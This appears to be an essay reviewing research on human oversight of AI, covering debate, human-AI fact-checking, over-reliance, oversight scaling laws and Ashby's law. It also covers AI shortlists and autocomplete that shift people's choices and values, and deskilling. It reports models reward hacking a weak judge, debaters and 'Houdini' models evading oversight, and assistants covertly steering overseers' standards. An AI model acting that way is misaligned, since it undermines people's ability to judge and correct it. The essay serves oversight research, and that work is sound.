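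Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison group, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, true or false, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). The debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. About four in ten of its members still chose the false statement after the debate.

People's confidence helped to show which judgments to trust. In a pooled sample, 61 per cent of judgments after a debate were correct. The figure was 75 per cent for judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only about a quarter were that confident. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had asked judges for probabilities for this reason. A judge who knows when a debate has settled nothing can withhold a verdict instead of favouring the more persuasive debater.

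When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. They also had panels of three copies of one model discuss a debate after reading it. A judge who alone held the correct view gave it up 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a judge who alone held the false view. In panels made up of different models, lone judges gave up the false view more often than the correct one. So it may not always be easier to argue for the truth, at least among similar judges.

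Debate may still help when developers train a model with a weaker AI as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on mathematics problems. When the judge scored answers without a debate, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic challenged each answer first, the judge remained accurate throughout training and the model became better at mathematics. The researchers could measure this because each problem had a checkable final answer. They warn that the critic may also learn to fool the judge unless developers constrain the critic.

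### Dividing the work by confidence

Another approach is to give people only the cases they judge better than AI does. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as final, and measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

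A judgment counted as correct if it matched a "golden" label of accurate or inaccurate from high-quality human raters. The scoring rules also settled some debatable matters in advance: calling a sentence unsupported or disputed counted as calling it inaccurate, and participants who said they couldn't tell were always marked wrong.

The fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for majority votes of human participants. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right on 71.3 per cent and the fact-checker on only 60.5 per cent. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain is small because people's 11-point advantage applies to only about a seventh of the sentences. It may also be somewhat overstated, since Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold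 using the same sentences.

When the work is divided this way, people cannot catch the fact-checker's confident mistakes. By these figures, it got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. No person would check the other 125 or so, which are more than half of its mistakes.

### When people trust the assistant too much

Jain and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment to see whether the fact-checker could help people with the doubtful sentences. Of the ten groups of participants, one worked alone and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

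Showing people search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Where the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5 per cent without the evidence and 64.0 per cent with it, and the difference was not significant.

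Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86 per cent where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided participants where the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. The two effects largely cancelled out, so average accuracy alone would have hidden them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that people who get an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

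One group saw the AI argue for both verdicts, much like a one-turn debate. This caused no over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. This version gave participants twice as much text as the next longest one, so they may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues also had not trained the model to argue both sides.

In a further round, majority votes by people who saw the evidence were right on 84.5 per cent of the doubtful sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the average participant's unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

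Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites a randomised study from 2023 in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure alone does not show that the AI made them less accurate, because they might have made more errors without it.

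### Fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions covering facts, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. For each question, they combined three people's answers into a committee answer and counted it as correct if it matched the dataset's reference answer.

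Without help, the committees were right on 62.5 per cent of questions and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. The committee was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent.

Shi and colleagues then showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. The table shows how often the committees were right:

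| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet was right | 76% | 84% |
| Where Sonnet was wrong | 37% | 21% |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |

With help, the committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. They were right and Sonnet was wrong on only about 7 per cent of all questions, so even someone who always knew whether to believe the committee or Sonnet would score only about 72 per cent. Offering several answers was meant to help people notice when the first was wrong, but they rarely did. On one dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

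A second method used Gemini to split questions into parts, much as Xu and colleagues had done. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent, but where Gemini was wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On a dataset about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones.

The results for unsafe plans matter most for oversight. Committees recognised 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's method. With help, they also became better at recognising safe plans. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to let an unsafe plan through than to block a safe one. An accuracy score that weights both mistakes equally implies that neither is worse.

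Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused all of the change. On two datasets, the assistants also lacked web search, while the models they were compared with had it. But the pattern matches the results of a controlled experiment by Jain and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found a milder effect when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was uncertain. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7 per cent. Most of the gain came on questions the model got right, but people's accuracy did not fall on questions it got wrong.

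People can correct an AI only if their mistakes differ from its mistakes, for the same reason that a panel of similar judges gains little from extra votes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of unaided people correlated with a model's errors at about 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60. Showing people the model's answers before they judge can reduce this advantage. Asking for their judgment first might preserve it, but Shi and colleagues have not tested this.

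Someone also has to decide whom to believe when a person and a model disagree. Shi and colleagues tested rules for making this choice on 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. On average, even the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 percentage points lower than always using whichever source, human or AI, was more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues' success therefore seems to depend on a task where the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

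### Oversight across a gap in ability

The overseers in these experiments were often nearly as accurate as the AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates what happens when the overseer is much weaker. AI models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In the paper's version of debate, the Guard is the judge, the debaters are Houdinis, and the Guard wins by choosing the answer in the dataset's key.

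They rated players with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as Guard, the overseer, and as Houdini, the model trying to mislead it. A Guard rated equal to Houdini has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9 per cent chance. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better at misleading a judge, which is encouraging for oversight.

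A weak overseer can supervise a far stronger system indirectly, by checking a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. This is much like Ashby's idea of amplifying in stages. Every step has to succeed, however, so adding steps helps only if it makes each one sufficiently easier.

Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time with the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tossed a coin. Their estimates for the other three games ranged from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent, though random guessing would almost never succeed in those games.

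The estimate of 51.7 per cent for a 400-point gap is extrapolated from lines fitted to the results, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The models dated from early 2025 or earlier and had no special training in debate, and no people acted as judges. The result gives reason to doubt that debate works automatically across a large gap, but it is not a reliable success rate for human overseers of today's systems.

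### Judging without an answer key

Researchers can use an answer key to tell good help from bad. If a participant changes a verdict from "accurate" to "inaccurate" after reading the AI's evidence, the researchers can check the key to see whether the change was an improvement. They are measuring judgment, meaning how accurately participants apply the standard set by the key. Even the datasets about deception and unsafe plans work this way, because someone had already decided what counted as deceptive or unsafe.

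Suppose an overseer has to decide how frankly a chatbot should speak to a grieving user. The overseer finds one reply too blunt, reads an AI's argument that honesty is a form of respect, and changes their mind. They may have noticed something they had missed, or given up a standard they had good reason to keep. Two overseers who disagree about how frank the chatbot should be could each write an answer key that marks the other wrong.

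Jain and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have no good way to get golden labels for moral questions. They also argue that human oversight will remain necessary however capable AI becomes, because people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. This is true in the sense that human preferences have to be preferences humans hold. But people can still misjudge what serves their preferences, so their authority over their values does not make every verdict they give accurate. For example, a householder might set the heating to 21 degrees when they would sleep better at 19.

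### A formula for adequate oversight

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron tried to turn Ashby's law into a test of whether a company has enough oversight. In *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), they require that:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

To oversee a company's AI agents, people must be able to handle the full variety of behaviour the agents can produce. Tools can extend what the overseers can handle by sorting cases, summarising them and passing on only the exceptions. If the overseers can handle 200 kinds of situation unaided and the agents can produce 10,000, the tools must multiply the overseers' capacity by at least 50. They must do so at the busiest moment, not just on average. If the company keeps adding agents, the gain from the tools has to keep growing too.

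The formula is a useful reminder that one person cannot supervise thousands of agents by reading everything they do. But like other strong versions of Ashby's law, it leaves out buffering. An agent may be able to word a polite email in a thousand ways, and if all are harmless, the overseer doesn't need to respond to any of them.

Telukunta and colleagues also state the requirement in terms of entropy, where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system's:

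H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents and the oversight system, which can never exceed H(O), so every oversight system meets the condition. Even an overseer who approves actions by tossing a coin meets it, because the tosses are independent of the agents and the right-hand side is therefore zero.

The version with G can fail, but it does not measure whether the overseers judge well. Showing people the AI's verdict might let them get through cases much faster, which would look like a higher gain. Experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues suggest that seeing the verdict might also make people miss more of the AI's mistakes.

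The formula also has no term for whether the overseers apply the right criterion. Suppose two banks use the same AI agents to decide on loans, and their teams of overseers are the same size and have the same tools. One team blocks loans that applicants could not afford to repay, while the other blocks loans to anyone from a poor district, whatever they earn. V(human), G and V(agents) are the same at both banks, so either both pass or both fail, and this would not change even if one team reversed every decision it made.

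Under Ashby's law, a looser criterion requires less variety. But the law depends only on how many outcomes are acceptable, not which ones, so a regulator that keeps a room far too hot can satisfy it as well as one that keeps the room comfortable.

Elsewhere in their framework, Telukunta and colleagues do give each agent a target, an "intent setpoint" derived from the task's specification. Overseers can then see how far the agent has strayed from that target. This helps when the specification is right, but it would not have stopped the agent that published the online shop's card numbers, because that agent's instructions did not mention them.

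## Can an AI assistant change the standards of the person it helps?

Amplified oversight relies on people to supply the selection criterion, but their AI assistant has many opportunities to change that criterion. The assistant often chooses which options the overseer sees and writes the arguments for those options. It may also do so much of the judging that the overseer gets out of practice.

### Control over the options

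de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, describe an AI agent's control over a shortlist as a function:

S: (C, X) → P(Y)

An agent draws up a shortlist from Y, the set of options that the rules allow, and a person then chooses from that shortlist. The selection function S takes the agent's internal state C and the situation X and returns one shortlist from P(Y), the collection of all possible shortlists. The agent has "selection power" if it alone controls S, because it can leave out permitted options, favour some over others and decide how to describe them.

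Suppose a householder can buy any of eight heating systems, would accept the best four, and may reject anything the assistant suggests. The assistant favours the system the householder would rank fourth, perhaps because the assistant's developer earns a commission on it. The assistant shows that system alongside two the householder would never accept. The householder compares all three carefully and buys the fourth-best of the eight. Rejecting the whole list would not help much, because the assistant could offer the same system again beside two other bad ones.

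The householder does most of the selecting, as measured in bits. The assistant contributes 1.4 bits by cutting eight systems to three, and the householder contributes 1.6 bits by choosing one of the three. The householder applies their own criterion, makes no mistake, and still gets what the assistant favours. A veto works like the price limit the husband sets in Ashby's example of buying a car. It rules out bad results but leaves someone else to pick among the acceptable ones.

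The householder's standard has not changed, but it has less effect on the result. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call it "cosmetic alignment" when every option shown obeys the rules but the outcomes still depart systematically from what the people in charge intended. An auditor who checked the shortlisted heating systems one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The proposed remedy is to take the shortlist away from the agent. A fixed program draws up a broad list, and the agent only scores the options and writes arguments for and against each. Another fixed program removes the weak options and chooses among the rest partly by lottery. In computer tests on financial tasks, attempts to bias the shortlist still succeeded 45 per cent of the time with every safeguard switched on. Across all the versions tested, inflating a favoured option's scores worked 83 per cent of the time, while attempts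 to change the order of the options never worked. The tests used a small pool of options and no human participants. They also included no attempt to leave options out, because that power had passed from the agent to whoever writes the program that lists the options.

### Opinions that follow the suggestions

People who write with autocomplete can also veto any suggestion by ignoring or deleting it. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues tested whether biased suggestions would change writers' opinions anyway (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

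In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from an AI model set up to favour testing. Afterwards, the opinions of those who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

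In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, and the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers measured the shift only shortly after the writing, so it may have faded.

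Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this happens by analysing 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and interviewing 19 other writers while replaying their sessions to them. A suggestion typically appeared when the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then stopped looking for their own idea, judged the suggested one and built on it if they agreed. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the analysis accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

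In these sessions, the AI was the generator and the writer was the selector. Ashby's amplifier needs a selector whose test stays the same whatever the generator produces. A crossword dictionary meets this condition because its words don't change, however many wrong strings are checked against it. The autocomplete experiments suggest that a person's test can shift towards what the generator produces.

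Opinions about fracking depend on facts as well as values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing values alone in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). They asked 53 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

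Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 right after it, and 6.8 at the two-week follow-up. For 26 people, the chatbot had also tried to raise some ratings, and these averaged 3.2, 4.4 and 4.7 at the same three points. Ratings of the other four acts did not change significantly.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people give them a second time, so the ratings might have shifted without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Ratings in the control condition stayed stable, but this is weak evidence against drift because their average was near the middle from the start. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so a changed rating may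 not lead to a changed decision.

The researchers had instructed all these assistants to take a side. An ordinary assistant might have less influence, although Bhat and colleagues point out that even a model that seems neutral has to select which examples and arguments to offer.

### Losing the skill to judge

Someone who can no longer judge a case unaided has to accept the assistant's verdict, whatever standard lies behind it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures to detect this. They first compare the person and the AI working together with the better of the two working alone:

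gain = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A)

Q_H is the person's performance, Q_A is the AI's, and Q_HA is their joint performance. If the person diagnoses 70 per cent of faults correctly, the AI 80 per cent and the two together 92 per cent, the gain is 0.15. Di Santi and Florida also test the person at intervals with the AI switched off and track how the score changes. They call the result amplification only if there is a gain and the unaided score does not fall. They call it delegation if people hand over their reasoning and their unaided score falls.

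Di Santi and Florida's results come entirely from a simulation of 1,000 artificial problem-solvers. The simulated workers learned nearly 50 times faster from tasks they did alone than from tasks they did with AI, and they lost skill through disuse. Across 2,640 combinations of settings, a worker and the AI together never outperformed the better of the two working alone. Removing the loss of skill did not change this, because an assisted worker in the model produced the AI's answer. Di Santi and Florida then added a term that let the worker's own skill improve the assisted answer, and 46 per cent of 1,215 further runs showed a gain.

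These results follow from how Di Santi and Florida built the model, so they don't show how fast real people lose skill. They do illustrate that an overseer who could spot a mistake adds nothing to the AI's answer if the job consists of clicking "approve".

There is some evidence that using AI has a short-term effect on people. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Those who had used AI and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who had never had it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, notes that such results alone do not establish a lasting loss of skill. People who have just lost a tool may simply be less willing to make an effort.

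Evidence from medicine covers longer periods but is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the fall.

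*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Once the analysis allowed for differences between patients, the first and last figures were not significantly different. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. The study therefore found neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain, although with 13 doctors it could have missed a modest effect.

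Less is known about checking claims, which is closer to what overseers of AI do. Trattner describes a four-week study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, declined from week to week. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the cause is unclear. Trattner proposes testing people after a delay, without AI and on claims they have not seen. The test should compare them with people who practised without AI and people who did something unrelated. AI users might do better than people with no practice but worse than people who practised without AI, so a study with only one comparison group could make the same assistant appear to help or hinder learning, depending on the group chosen.

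These tests all measure judgment. A person could keep every skill they measure and still have adopted the assistant's values.

### Changing one's mind for good reasons

A change of standard can also be an improvement. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women after seeing an AI's recommendations. The recommendations strengthened or reversed stereotyped choices, depending on how the researchers had set up the AI. Many people would be glad of an assistant that reversed their stereotyped choices. An assistant can also remind someone of something they had forgotten to consider, or point out that two of their principles conflict.

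Sophie Bridgers, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the fact-checking experiments with Gemini, has proposed using AI this way to write a constitution, the document that sets out how an AI should behave. Carefully chosen and trained people would discuss a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply in various situations. They would then criticise the draft, and the AI would revise it. The AI could also challenge a criticism that contradicted something they had said earlier.

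Suppose a group is using an AI to draft rules for a care-home assistant. The group wants the assistant to respect residents' privacy and to tell families about any danger. The AI drafts both rules, then describes a resident who has had a fall and asks the assistant not to tell her daughter. The group had not noticed that the rules could conflict, and now has to decide which comes first. The AI has improved the standard in the group's own judgment, because it pointed out the conflict and left the group to resolve it.

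But the AI also chose the example. After reading about the fall, the group might put safety above privacy. If the AI had instead described a resident hiding a new romance from a disapproving family, the group might have strengthened the privacy rule. The AI controls the shortlist of cases, much as the householder's assistant controls the shortlist of heating systems. The group could reduce this influence by writing some cases themselves or taking them from real complaints.

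One critic of the proposal doubted that better deliberation would make people's answers more accurate. People's conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read or how someone frames an argument, and some people may regard their snap judgments as part of what they value. The critic would prefer AI to learn an account of human values that allows for such inconsistency. That approach would avoid relying on one group's discussion, but someone would still have to decide which inconsistencies are mistakes. Bridgers answers that people must ultimately decide whether a constitution is reasonable.

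### Telling persuasion from improvement

The simplest precaution is to record a person's judgment before the assistant gives its own. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A record can show that the person's judgment changed, but not whether it improved or whether the assistant caused the change.

People's ratings also change when no assistant is arguing with them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale could confidently be treated as real. But the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria stayed stable, so a person's rating can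 change even if their standards don't. Comparing many people with a control group, as the second autocomplete experiment did, can detect a much smaller average shift, but it can't show which individuals the assistant influenced.

Another check is to present the same arguments in a different form. In the first autocomplete experiment, another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions. If the arguments alone had changed people's minds, the two forms should have worked about equally well, unless people read the suggestions more attentively. This check can reveal the influence of the format, but it would miss the effect of leaving out every argument for the other side.

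An overseer could also consult several independent assistants. If the overseer's verdict depends on which assistant they used, they have reason to reconsider it, though one assistant may have pointed out something true that the others missed. Agreement is also hard to interpret. Bhat and colleagues note that language models often reflect the values in their training data, and tend to match dominant American values better than those of other cultures. An overseer outside the United States might consult assistants from three companies and get the same American assumption from each.

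Finally, someone could explain to the overseer how the assistant may have influenced them and ask whether they stand by their new view. If they don't, they have a good reason to distrust the change. But when the autocomplete researchers told participants about the bias afterwards, the participants' opinions stayed where the suggestions had moved them. Some may have found the arguments convincing on reflection, while others may have been judging the change by a standard that came from the change itself.
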